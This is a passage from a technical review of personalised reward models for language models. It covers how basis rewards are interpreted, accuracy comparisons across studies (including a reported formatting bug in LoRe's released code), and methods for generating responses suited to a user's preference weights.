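The population direction describes only what people share. To find readable dimensions of disagreement, Eldagla and colleagues propose working with each user's deviation from the shared reward. They convert these deviations to embedding coefficients, which do not depend on the mixing. They then subtract the coefficients' average, find the principal axes by SVD and apply a varimax rotation to make the axes easier to read.

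Varimax, a standard tool of factor analysis, looks for axes on which each score is either large or close to zero. If s_uk is user u's score on axis k, it chooses the rotation that maximises

Σ_k (variance over users of s_uk²).

The same criterion can be applied to the axes' coefficients, but users' scores make the simplest example. Suppose four users deviate from the average on concision and warmth by (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These deviations vary equally in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot single out one pair of axes. On the original axes, the squared scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 for concision and 0, 0, 1, 1 for warmth. Each set has a variance of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, every squared score is 0.5 and the total variance is 0. Varimax maximizes this total, so it selects the concision and warmth axes.

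The method depends on people having strong views about only a few things. Suppose four users all care about both qualities, with deviations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). On the original axes every squared score is 1, so the criterion is 0, its lowest possible value. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two squared scores of 2 and two of 0 on each axis, which raises the criterion to 2. Varimax therefore selects "concise and warm" and "concise but cold" as the axes, even though the users' views on the two qualities are independent. RFM's simulated raters resemble these four users, since they like or dislike every one of 13 features. PReF's simulated users have only two traits each, which is closer to what the method requires.

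Rotation also cannot create differences that are not in the data. On real choices, Eldagla and colleagues found that users' directions were nearly the same as the population direction, and that their deviations from it carried no reproducible personal signal. Principal axes of such deviations would mostly describe noise, but a language model would still name them if asked.

### Choosing the names in advance

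Developers can also decide what the bases mean before fitting them, as in ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Shenfeld and colleagues count it among the methods that combine separately trained rewards for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Named objectives largely solve the labelling problem. Developers can test each function against new ratings of the property it is named for, and because the functions are fixed, mixing them would change their meaning. If no function is a weighted sum of the others, enough varied comparisons determine a user's weights.

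The drawback is that someone has to supply the list and the ratings. Detailed human ratings are expensive, and ratings from a language model can introduce that model's biases. The list may also miss what people disagree about. For example, someone who wants a religious reply to a question about grief and someone who wants a secular one may give helpfulness the same weight but disagree about which reply is helpful.

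Concepts with different names can also overlap. In RBD's library, five concepts related to quality amount to about 1.5 independent dimensions, so a user's choices would reveal little about the weight on each.

Barreto and colleagues suggest a combination, in which developers add hand-made features for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality to the learned ones. This keeps the named features readable, but the weights on them can remain ambiguous. Let φ_n be a named feature and φ_l a learned one. For any number c,

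w_n φ_n + w_l φ_l = (w_n − c w_l) φ_n + w_l (φ_l + c φ_n).

A learned feature can include part of a named one, such as safety, and the user's weight on the named feature then changes to compensate. A user could appear to care a lot about safety in one fit and not at all in another that makes the same predictions. Requiring the learned scores to be uncorrelated with the named ones over a fixed set of responses would prevent this.

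### Components found without knowing who chose

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) proposes Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), which need neither named objectives nor user IDs. For each of about 550,000 preference pairs, the method subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. It uses the principal components of these differences as the bases, which avoids joint training that can be unstable. A new user's weights depend on how well each component predicts a few of that user's choices.

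To see what the components measure, Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on sets of comparisons that each concern one attribute. These are the results with embeddings from a reward model based on Gemma 2B, where the numbering of the components starts at 0:

| Attribute | Ordinary reward, one trained layer | Best of 100 components | Which component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
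| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |

Picking the best of 100 components exaggerates the accuracy, but only by a limited amount. With just over 80 comparisons per attribute, the best of 100 components guessing at random would score about 64%. Components 9 and 12 clearly respond to something related to humour and storytelling. But component 9 is also the joint best for user-friendliness, so "humour" is not an adequate name for it. Luo and colleagues write that they did not examine each component to identify its attribute.

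Good predictions after adaptation do not show that the components are meaningful either. With five examples of an attribute, a weighted sum of 100 components averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for a weighted sum of 100 random directions and 71.4% for the ordinary reward. Most of the gain therefore came from having many directions to combine.

More basically, the components barely depend on what people chose. Principal component analysis uses the products zzᵀ, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged. The choices matter only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. Two populations with exactly opposite tastes would therefore get the same components from the same pairs. The components show how the responses' embeddings differ and cannot show how people differ.

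Luo and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the best reward direction w is approximately a principal component. They approximate 1 − σ(s) by ½ + cs for small s and obtain the condition Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences and λ is the strength of a penalty. But c is −¼, so any nonzero w would need a negative eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has none, so the only solution is w = 0. The experiments can still show that the components are useful, but the derivation does not explain why.

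### Sparse features

Several recent papers break preferences down into much smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. If d_j is the direction of feature j and a_j says how active it is in a response, then the embedding is approximately Σ_j a_j d_j, with most of the a_j equal to zero. For a reward with embedding coefficients r_u,

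r_u · e(x, y) ≈ Σ_j a_j (r_u · d_j).

The number r_u · d_j measures how much feature j raises or lowers user u's reward. It depends only on the user's total reward, so mixing the bases does not change it.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to label such features from the texts that activate them. One feature responds to structured content about calculation or programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The paper then groups the features by whether their activity agrees or conflicts with human preferences. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features most closely tied to a particular preference. For truthfulness, four of the top ten have labels directly related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

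Researchers can also test a label directly by switching its feature on and off. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains an adapter on preference data to steer a language model through its sparse features. If strengthening a feature labelled "ethics" makes new responses discuss ethics more, that supports the label with evidence the labeller did not have.

These labels describe preferences pooled over many people, and the features may differ between autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Eldagla and colleagues used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to compare RBD's population direction with the pretrained reward model. The two directions shared one of their 50 most important features on PRISM and two on Community Alignment, so they look different in the dictionary, but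 the researchers did not name the features. Applying this approach to individuals would require computing r_u · d_j for each user and checking that the results stay similar when estimated from other choices by the same person.

### Whether a style is a value

Most of the dimensions that researchers have planted or named concern style. PReF's seven attributes are length, formality, humour, politeness, enthusiasm, confidence and how engaging a response is. Barreto and colleagues deliberately chose features that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as the number of adverbs. Confidence, fluency and formatting passed RBD's test, but safety and the concept called "values" did not.

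Despite that result, the annotators may still have cared about values. If half of them want religious comfort and half want secular comfort, the two preferences cancel out in the population direction. A shared reward is therefore least likely to include the values that annotators disagree about most.

In ordinary use, a value is something a person considers important, applies across situations and would give up other things for. A preference for bullet points rarely fits this definition, but some style preferences express a value, as when someone wants plain language because they believe everybody should be able to follow medical advice. A choice between two responses records the preference but not the reason for it.

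Style and content also tend to vary together. If the religious replies in a dataset are longer than the secular ones, a single basis can reward both length and religion, and a user's weight on it could reflect either. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count alone predicted only 50.8% of the choices on Community Alignment. This rules out a strong shared preference for longer or shorter answers, but an even split between people who like long answers and people who like short ones would give the same figure.

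Researchers could separate style from moral or religious content by writing some pairs of responses with the same content in different styles, and others with the same length and format but different moral or religious content. A basis that responds only to the first kind of pair measures style, and "taste" is a more accurate word for a person's weight on it. Before calling that weight a value, researchers should at least check that it holds across topics and that the person recognises it as important. A preference about length would often fail these checks, since someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about an illness has no general commitment to either.

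## How well the models predict simulated and real people's choices

A personal reward model is worth its extra complexity only if it predicts people's choices better than a single reward model trained on the same comparisons. LoRe's first results showed large gains for both simulated and real people, but later studies found small gains or none for real people.

### LoRe's published results

In April 2025, Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pretrained reward model, a single reward trained on all users' choices, and two other personal methods, VPL and PAL. The trained methods all used the same frozen embeddings. These held-out accuracies are averages over seen and unseen users:

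| Data | Users | Pretrained model | Single reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | Simulated | 77.3% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | Simulated | 77.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 94.1% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | Simulated | 83.2% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | Real | 56.8% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
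| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | Real | 56.8% | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | Real | 58.0% | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% |

The most diverse simulated users each follow one of PersonalLLM's ten reward models almost exclusively. The least diverse spread their weight over more of the models, which makes their preferences more alike. LoRe's lead over the single reward falls from 7.4 percentage points for the most diverse users to 2.8 for the least diverse, as expected if the gain comes from modelling disagreement between users.

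The single reward is still right 86.4% of the time for the most diverse users, probably partly because each pair contains a user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight, and reward models tend to give similar rankings at the extremes.

Among real people, LoRe's lead was largest on PRISM, at 8.5 points. This is surprising because PRISM had the fewest comparisons per person, with an average of fewer than four left after the team set aside half of each participant's conversations for testing. For unseen users, LoRe scored 71.0% and the single reward 61.0%, so those few answers appeared to raise the score by ten percentage points. RFM could not match a single reward with five answers per rater, even though its simulated raters never made a mistake.

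### A fault in LoRe's released code

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues reported a bug in the data preparation code that LoRe's developers released. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses kept their list punctuation when the code inserted them into the chat format. For example, a chosen response might read "Try a short walk." and a rejected one "['Try a long bath.']".

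A reward model could therefore recognise the rejected response by its brackets without learning anything about what people like. The held-out pairs contained the same brackets, so testing on them didn't expose the problem. The brackets also marked the rejected response for every user, so all of LoRe's bases converged on the one direction that detects them.

When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59. These figures appear to be for PRISM, because the team recomputed its PRISM embeddings after finding the formatting fault. With the fault fixed, LoRe no longer did better than the pretrained reward model, which scores 0.59 on PRISM.

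Bose and colleagues published an accuracy of 71.0% for PRISM, not 0.98. Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, attribute the high published accuracies to the same fault. Outsiders can't check the correspondence, and it is unclear how the fault would lead to 71% instead of 98%. If brackets had marked every rejected response in the published test, the single reward should have learned to detect them too, since it is a linear function of the same embeddings, but it scored only 62.5%.

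PAL scored 70.8% for seen PRISM users in the 2025 paper, but only 60.8% and 61.7% in two later studies. This suggests that whatever raised the 2025 paper's PRISM figures wasn't specific to LoRe.

The released code contained a second error. It used one column of an internal layer as the pretrained model's reward direction, instead of reading the direction from the model's final scoring layer. As a result, the baseline for the pretrained model was wrong, and so was the target for LoRe's optional pull towards that model.

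The published PRISM result is therefore not reliable evidence for personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues did not retest LoRe on TL;DR or PersonalLLM, but other teams have.

### Two later comparisons

Cai and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward in January 2026 as part of their tests of MRM, using the same kind of embeddings as the original study. Lee and colleagues did so in April 2026 in their tests of VRF, but trained a whole language model with 0.6 billion parameters for each method. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy of the single reward and the second is that of LoRe:

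| Data | LoRe's own paper | Tests of MRM | Tests of VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.4% → 93.8% | – | 90.4% → 89.0% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 93.2% → 96.0% | – | 94.7% → 92.6% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 60.0% → 65.6% | 67.8% → 68.3% | 59.5% → 61.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 63.7% → 66.5% | 68.1% → 68.6% | 60.9% → 61.7% |
| PRISM | 62.5% → 71.0% | 64.4% → 63.0% | 60.1% → 60.0% |

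LoRe's advantage on PRISM disappeared in both later studies. On TL;DR, it shrank to between 0.5 and 1.8 points. TL;DR has only 40 workers, and each study split this same group into seen and unseen users differently, so even a consistent lead may not extend to other people.

Part of LoRe's original lead on TL;DR may come from a weak baseline. With 100 comparisons per seen user, the single reward trained by Cai and colleagues reached 67.8%, higher than LoRe's published 65.6%. Their figure for the pretrained reward model was also higher, at 62.6% compared with 56.8%. The wrong reward direction in LoRe's code could explain that difference.

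### Simulated users who certainly differ

In tests by Lee and colleagues on PersonalLLM, a single reward for all users beat LoRe, PAL, VPL and PReF. This is odd, because the simulated users are designed to have different tastes. Only VRF beat the single reward, scoring 95.3% against 90.4% for the most diverse users.

LoRe can represent any single reward by making all its bases identical, so its lower score must come from how it was fitted. PReF shows one way fitting can fail. It scored 94.4% for the most diverse seen users but 81.1% for the unseen ones, whose weights it estimated from nine comparisons each. A personal model can therefore score lower than a single reward even when people's preferences differ greatly.

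The comparison may also have favoured VRF, because Lee and colleagues tuned each of the other methods using its original protocol. Those protocols were designed for other language models and, in LoRe's case, for frozen embeddings.

Barreto and colleagues simulated users that were closer to real people. In the test described earlier, they used existing reward models, one at a time, as the new user, with eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Each of these models had been trained on many people's choices, so its preferences weren't invented for the test. After 50 comparisons, RFM matched or significantly beat the single reward in most cases.

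The task is hard for a single reward because the researchers removed every pair on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority. On UltraFeedback, the remaining pairs split the eight users five to three or four to four, so a single reward can match at most five of them, or 62.5%, on any pair. On PersonalLLM, it can match at most seven of the ten.

Leaving one user out makes the task even harder. Suppose the eight users split four to four on a pair. Whichever user is left out, four of the other seven disagree with that user, so a single reward that follows the majority of its training users mispredicts the left-out user's choice on this pair in all eight rounds.

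Removing the pairs that nearly everyone agrees on is a sensible way to test whether RFM can model disagreement. But the size of its lead on the remaining pairs doesn't show how much a personal model would gain on ordinary ones.

Barreto and colleagues conjecture that RFM's lead would be larger with the real people behind these reward models, because averaging over many people smooths out their differences. It is plausible that the people differ more than the models do. But people, unlike reward models, may answer the same question differently each time, and many would stop well before the fiftieth comparison.

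### Small gains for real people

Two newer methods, VRF and MRM, predicted real people's choices more accurately than a single reward. On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for the single reward. MRM's lead was smaller, at 64.9% against 64.4% for a single reward with the same embeddings. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen user, VRF led by 2.0 percentage points and MRM by 1.2.

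These differences are small but probably not just chance. On PRISM, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.3 points for VRF and 0.5 for the single reward. The cause of the differences is less certain. Like MRM, VRF may simply have learned a better shared reward, since its loss function and output layers also differ from the single reward's. Neither paper checks this by giving every user the same weights after training.

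Cai and colleagues observe that most personalised methods improved little on the single reward. They suggest that strong personal signals are hard for these methods to extract from so few comparisons.

### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues measured what the personal part of RBD contributes by setting every user's deviation to zero after training. They did this for 200 Community Alignment annotators with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 bases, using five random seeds.

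Accuracy changed by an average of −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. The full model was right about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model. Since the personal part made no detectable difference, the whole three-point gain came from the population direction. The personal part made no detectable difference without the penalty on the deviations either, so the penalty doesn't explain its lack of effect.

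With about 9,000 held-out pairs for the annotators, the test was sensitive enough to detect a modest gain. If the personal part had changed the predicted choice in 5% of those pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about √(0.05/9,000) = 0.0024, so a gain of half a percentage point would be about two standard errors. The actual standard error is somewhat larger, because up to three pairs come from the same choice.

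New users did not benefit either. Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 annotators, fixed the bases and the shared weights, and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60:

| Comparisons per new user | Population direction only | With a fitted deviation | Difference in points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 (1.3) |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 (1.0) |
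| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 (0.4) |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 (0.3) |

Adaptation never beat the population direction. With five or ten comparisons it seems to have fitted noise, although three random seeds are too few to be sure that it made predictions worse. For these new annotators, the population direction beat the pretrained reward model by 2.9 points, almost as much as for the people whose choices it was trained on.

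Predicting one user's choices with another user's reward greatly lowered accuracy for the simulated users but made almost no difference on PRISM or Community Alignment.

People's shared preferences are easier to find than their individual ones. Eldagla and colleagues split the annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction.

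But these shared preferences depend on the dataset. The population direction from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6%. It may reflect PRISM's particular topics, participants or ways of producing responses.

### Planting preferences to test the method

RBD could also find no personal preferences because it can't detect them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in two kinds of data and tried to recover them.

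The first kind of test used the 60 simulated users described earlier, with an average of 240 pairs each. In one run, the pretrained reward model predicted users' choices correctly 48% of the time, a single trained direction 52%, and directions fitted to individual users 91%. RBD can therefore find personal preferences when they are strong and users choose without error.

RBD was less successful at telling users apart. In roughly half of the cases, a user's fitted direction was closer to someone else's true direction than to the user's own. Directions accurate enough to predict choices may still be too inaccurate to identify a person or to serve as a reliable profile of their tastes.

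The second test planted a preference in the embeddings of real PRISM responses:

1. Choose a direction in the embedding space, either at random or one that represents confidence or fluency.
2. Divide the users into two groups, one that likes this direction and one that dislikes it.
3. For each pair, take the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and remove the part that lies along the direction.
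4. Add a new part along the direction, with a sign that matches the user's group and a length set by the researchers.
5. Fit RBD with 15 pairs per user and test it on other pairs.

Accuracy for a random direction was 0.54 with nothing added and rose to 0.83 when the added part was half as long as a typical embedding difference. Directions fitted to individual users reached 0.88, while one direction for everybody stayed at 0.57. The results for confidence and fluency were almost the same. Fifteen pairs per person are therefore enough to find a preference this strong.

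But the planted preference was very strong. If the original difference has length 1 and the new part has length 0.5, the new part accounts for 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the squared length of the sum. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions normally accounts for about 0.02%. The planted preference was also present and consistent in every pair. The next reported strength is eight times greater, so the test doesn't show how weak a preference RBD can detect.

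Both tests also use planted preferences that are linear in the embedding, the only kind RBD can represent. If people disagree about something the embedding doesn't record, neither test would reveal it. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

### Too few comparisons from each person

The evidence on Community Alignment doesn't fit well with the idea that a shortage of comparisons explains the results. In that case, the gain from personal weights should grow as people answer more questions, but RBD found no gain among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250.

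Even these annotators may have supplied too little data. At three pairs per choice, 250 pairs represent only about 83 choices, of which about 50 were available for training. The sample of 37 people is also small. The test would be worth repeating with people who have made several hundred separate choices.

TL;DR provides more comparisons per person, and LoRe beat a single reward there in all three studies. But when seen users supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, its lead fell from 1.8 to 0.8 points in Lee and colleagues' tests and stayed at 0.5 points in Cai and colleagues' tests. The single reward also improves with more data, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

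A shortage of data remains a plausible explanation for the PRISM results. Most participants supplied fewer than 20 comparisons. RBD recovered a planted preference from 15 comparisons, but that preference was probably much stronger than real tastes.

### Embeddings that omit what people disagree about

The frozen embeddings that LoRe and RBD use come from an ordinary reward model and may not record what people disagree about. If this is the problem, training the whole language model with user IDs should help.

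Lee and colleagues trained the whole model, but LoRe still only tied with the single reward on PRISM, and VRF led by 1.7 points. Frozen embeddings are therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle. However, the 623 seen users supplied about 5,700 training comparisons in total, and a language model with 0.6 billion parameters may need many more to learn qualities it didn't already represent.

Fine-tuning a larger model on all of Community Alignment would be a better test. If removing the personal weights then lowered accuracy, frozen embeddings would be a likely reason for RBD's result.

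### Pairs that differ mainly in quality

If one response in each pair is clearly better, people should nearly always agree and a good single reward should predict nearly all their choices, so personal weights can't help much. But single rewards predict real choices correctly only 60% to 70% of the time. Either these rewards measure quality poorly, or something else also makes people's choices hard to predict.

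How researchers pair responses can make differences in quality more prominent. Lee and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-rated responses from each PRISM interaction, which leaves out many close calls that personal taste might decide. Community Alignment should have less of this problem because its responses deliberately represent diverse values, but RBD's personal part made no difference there.

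Researchers could test the explanation with the Community Alignment prompts that ten or more people annotated. If differences in quality hide personal tastes, personal weights should improve predictions on pairs the annotators disagreed on, even though the weights don't improve predictions on average.

### Noisy answers

People may also choose carelessly, misread a response or have no strong opinion. If someone picks the response they prefer only 75% of the time, no model can predict more than 75% of their choices on average. If a shared reward already predicts 67% of those choices, personal weights could add at most eight percentage points. Noise also makes the weights harder to estimate, so the achievable gain would be smaller.

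Many of the simulations leave out noise. The simulated users in PersonalLLM and the raters in RFM always pick the response with the higher score. Eldagla and colleagues even removed pairs on which their simulated users were nearly indifferent. The missing noise could explain much of why the gains are large for simulated users and small for real people.

### Little stable difference between people

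The remaining possibility is that people's tastes differ too little, or change too much from one topic to the next, for a fixed list of weights to capture. If so, another person's reward should predict a person's choices as well as that person's own reward does, as Eldagla and colleagues found. But noisy answers or too few comparisons could produce the same result, because a badly estimated personal reward predicts choices no better than somebody else's.

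In a survey of 15,000 people by Zhang and colleagues, a substantial share leaned clearly towards particular values, which suggests that some differences between people are real. But each person made only 20 choices, so some would appear to lean one way by chance even if everyone had the same tastes.

Asking people the same questions twice would help to separate the explanations. Let p_u be the probability that user u picks the first response in a pair. If u answers twice, independently, the two answers agree with probability p_u² + (1 − p_u)². Answers from two different users, u and v, agree with probability p_u p_v + (1 − p_u)(1 − p_v). Averaging over a large population gives

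agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × (variance of p_u across users).

Users A and B from the earlier example pick the first response with probabilities 0.82 and 0.35. If half the population is like A and half like B, people agree with their own earlier answers 62% of the time and with other people's answers 51% of the time. This 11-point gap measures how much people differ, and it doesn't depend on any reward model or embedding.

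Different results would favour different explanations. The percentages here are only illustrative:

| Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The pairs differ mainly in quality |
| 60% | 60% | Answers are noisy, and people hardly differ |
| 90% | 60% | People differ, but the models have too little data or the wrong features |

The second round should come late enough that people have forgotten their first answers. Even a large difference wouldn't guarantee that personal weights can work, since someone may have a firm opinion about one pair that doesn't help predict their other choices.

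## Producing responses that suit a user's weights

A personal reward model only scores text, so a system must use it with a language model to write for a particular user. Training a separate language model for each person would take far more computation than fitting K weights. Developers can instead choose among finished responses, steer the model while it writes, or combine a few models that are each optimized for one basis reward.

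### Choosing among finished responses

For best-of-n sampling, suppose the language model has written four replies to someone who slept badly, and the bases again score concision and warmth:

| Reply | Basis scores | User A (1, 0.5) | User B (0.2, 1) | Average weights (0.6, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | (3, −1) | 2.50 | −0.40 | 1.05 |
| Short and friendly | (2, 1.5) | **2.75** | 1.90 | **2.33** |
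| Long and warm | (0, 3) | 1.50 | **3.00** | 2.25 |
| Compromise | (1.2, 2) | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.22 |

User A receives the short, friendly reply, and user B receives the long, warm one. A shared reward with the average weights would give both users the short, friendly reply, so personal weights change only B's reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B prefers the long, warm reply with probability σ(3.0 − 1.9) = 0.75.

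No user with non-negative weights receives the compromise. A 60/40 mix of the friendly reply's scores and the warm reply's scores is (1.2, 2.1), which is at least as high as the compromise on both bases, so for any such user one of those two replies scores at least as high as the compromise. Choosing responses by weighted sum can therefore exclude balanced ones even for users who care about both qualities.

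Because the reward is linear in the weights, the network that computes the bases runs once per reply, however many users the system serves. Ranking the same replies for another user takes only K multiplications per reply. But most users write their own prompts, so the system usually has to generate and score n new replies for each prompt.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found that scoring a pool of replies with an eight-billion-parameter reward model takes about as much compute as generating it. They replaced the reward model with a network of 1 to 30 million parameters that uses the internal states the language model has already computed. The small network picked better replies than four general reward models on all nine datasets. It learns from users' own writing rather than from comparisons, and it matched personal reward models such as PReF and LoRe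 on the dataset where the team could compare them.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much a perfect selector could gain by picking the candidate whose wording overlapped most with what the user had written. This overlap kept rising as the pool grew, while results from the best general reward model levelled off almost immediately. They conclude that language models already produce well-personalised responses and that the difficulty is finding them. However, a real selector has no access to the user's own text, so it could not achieve all of this gain.

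### Steering the model as it writes

Guided decoding produces a single response and adjusts the probability of each token on the way. A reward model scores finished responses, so the system needs an estimate of how a partial response will turn out. Let V_k(s) be the expected score on basis k if the next token is s and the original model then finishes the response. The expected weighted reward is Σ_k w_uk V_k(s), because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Developers can therefore train K value functions once and combine them for any user:

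new probability of s ∝ original probability of s × e^(Σ_k w_uk V_k(s)/β).

A smaller β makes the steering stronger. Suppose the original model opens its reply with "Try" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. The expected basis scores are (2, 0.5) for replies that open with "Try" and (1, 2) for those that open with "Sorry". If β is 1, the probability of "Try" rises to 66% for A and falls to 29% for B.

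The rule is an approximation because the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model depends on the average of e^(reward/β) over possible endings, and that average doesn't split into K separate averages. Shenfeld and colleagues used a method of this kind, value augmented sampling, in their PRISM experiments.

*CARD* (2026) applies the factorization to the token scores. At each step, a shared matrix turns the model's internal state into J style signals. The method multiplies each signal by the user's weight for it, and a second shared matrix converts the results into an adjustment to every token's score. The adjustments are again linear in the user's weights, and the language model stays frozen.

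Steering generation takes less compute than generating a pool of responses but may achieve less. Ma and colleagues also used their small network for guided decoding, intervening only where the language model's next-token prediction was uncertain. This achieved part of the gain from best-of-n while generating only one response, but most of the possible improvement still required a pool.

### Mixing models tuned to the bases

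Developers can also tune one language model to each basis and mix their predictions. Let π₀ be the original model and π_k a model tuned to basis k. Tuning usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Bose and colleagues start their derivation of LoRe's basis policies from the known solution to this problem:

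π_k(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(φ_k(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x),

where Z_k(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the basis gives

φ_k(x, y) = β log(π_k(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z_k(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The tuned models thus contain the same information about preferences as the bases. The ideal model for user u has the same form, with the user's whole reward in the exponent. Substituting the bases gives

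π_u(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) Π_k (π_k(y | x)/π₀(y | x))^(w_uk).

If the weights sum to one, π₀ cancels and the user's model is a weighted geometric average of the K tuned models. Adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities, with the user's weights as exponents, so adapting to a new user only requires changing the exponents, without further training.

Bose and colleagues also show that developers could skip the reward model. They replace each basis in the joint training loss with β log(π_k/π₀), which trains the K language models (the basis policies) and the users' weights directly on the comparisons. For a new user, the language models stay frozen and only the user's weights change. Adapting to that user takes more computation than it does with a reward model. With 12 bases and ten comparisons, the system has to compute the probability of each of 20 responses under 13 language models,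 whereas a reward model outputs all 12 scores for a response in one pass. LoRe's experiments test only predictions of users' choices, not the basis policies.

The formula applies to whole responses, and there are too many of these to list. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore apply it one token at a time, always choosing the token with the highest weighted product. Suppose a model tuned for concision gives "Try" a probability of 0.8, one tuned for warmth gives it 0.3, and "Sorry" is the only alternative. For a user with weights of (0.7, 0.3), the mixed probability of "Try" is 0.67, so the reply opens with "Try". For a user with weights of (0.2, 0.8), it is 0.40, so the reply opens with "Sorry".

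An older method, rewarded soups, averages the parameters of the tuned models instead of their predictions. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model for a mixture of rewards is not always one of these averages. When they weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally, mixing predictions achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging parameters. Retraining a model for the exact mixture did better at balancing harmlessness and humour, but the retraining would have to be repeated for every set of weights.

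| Method | What developers prepare once | Cost of each response |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | K bases | Generating and scoring n responses |
| Guided decoding | K value functions | One generation, with value estimates at each token |
| Mixed predictions | K tuned models | One generation, with all K models running |
| Averaged parameters | K tuned models with the same architecture | One generation from one model, after merging for each user |

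Shi and colleagues assume few objectives, often under five. RFM's 32 bases would require 32 tuned models, although low-rank adapters on one shared model would save memory. Many different sets of learned bases also give users identical rewards, so a single basis may describe nobody's taste. A model tuned hard to that basis may write badly, even if the right mixture would suit people.

### Tests with simulated users and judges

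In simulation, the formula that generates a user's choices can also score the responses picked for that user. Barreto and colleagues generated 40 responses to each UltraFeedback test prompt with two Gemma 2 models. They fitted RFM to 30 comparisons from each of 500 unseen simulated users, then picked a response once with RFM and once with a shared reward. RFM's pick scored higher more often under the user's formula, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. The candidates came from different language models than the training responses, so RFM's bases generalized to new text, at least for these simple simulated tastes.

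Researchers can't use people's recorded choices to compare newly generated responses, because nobody in the dataset has read them. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers usually use language models as judges instead, and that these models tend to favour majority preferences and undervalue those of minorities.

Lee and colleagues used such a judge for VRF. For each test prompt from unseen PRISM participants, GPT-5 mini wrote eight candidate responses in styles named after the learned bases. GPT-5.1 then read the participant's profile and compared each method's pick with that of a shared reward. VRF did best in every group of users, including those with only three to five comparisons. But Lee and colleagues report each win rate relative to the lowest in the experiment, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell how often VRF's pick beat the shared reward's.

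Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a much simpler method. Each PRISM participant had written a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the language model about how to behave. A language model judged the responses against non-personalised ones:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Participant's own system prompt | 61.9% |
| PReF, 5 answers | 76.7% |
| PReF, 10 answers | 80.2% |

GPT-4o played the participant to give PReF its answers, whereas the real participant wrote the system prompt. If the judge imitates participants in much the same way, PReF was fitted to answers close to the judge's own. The language model given the system prompts also had only seven billion parameters, and a current model might follow them much better. Comparing PReF with a shared reward is more informative about the weights. PReF's win rate was about ten percentage points higher than the shared reward's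 on PRISM and over 25 points higher on the Attributes data, again with simulated users.

### PReF's study with volunteers

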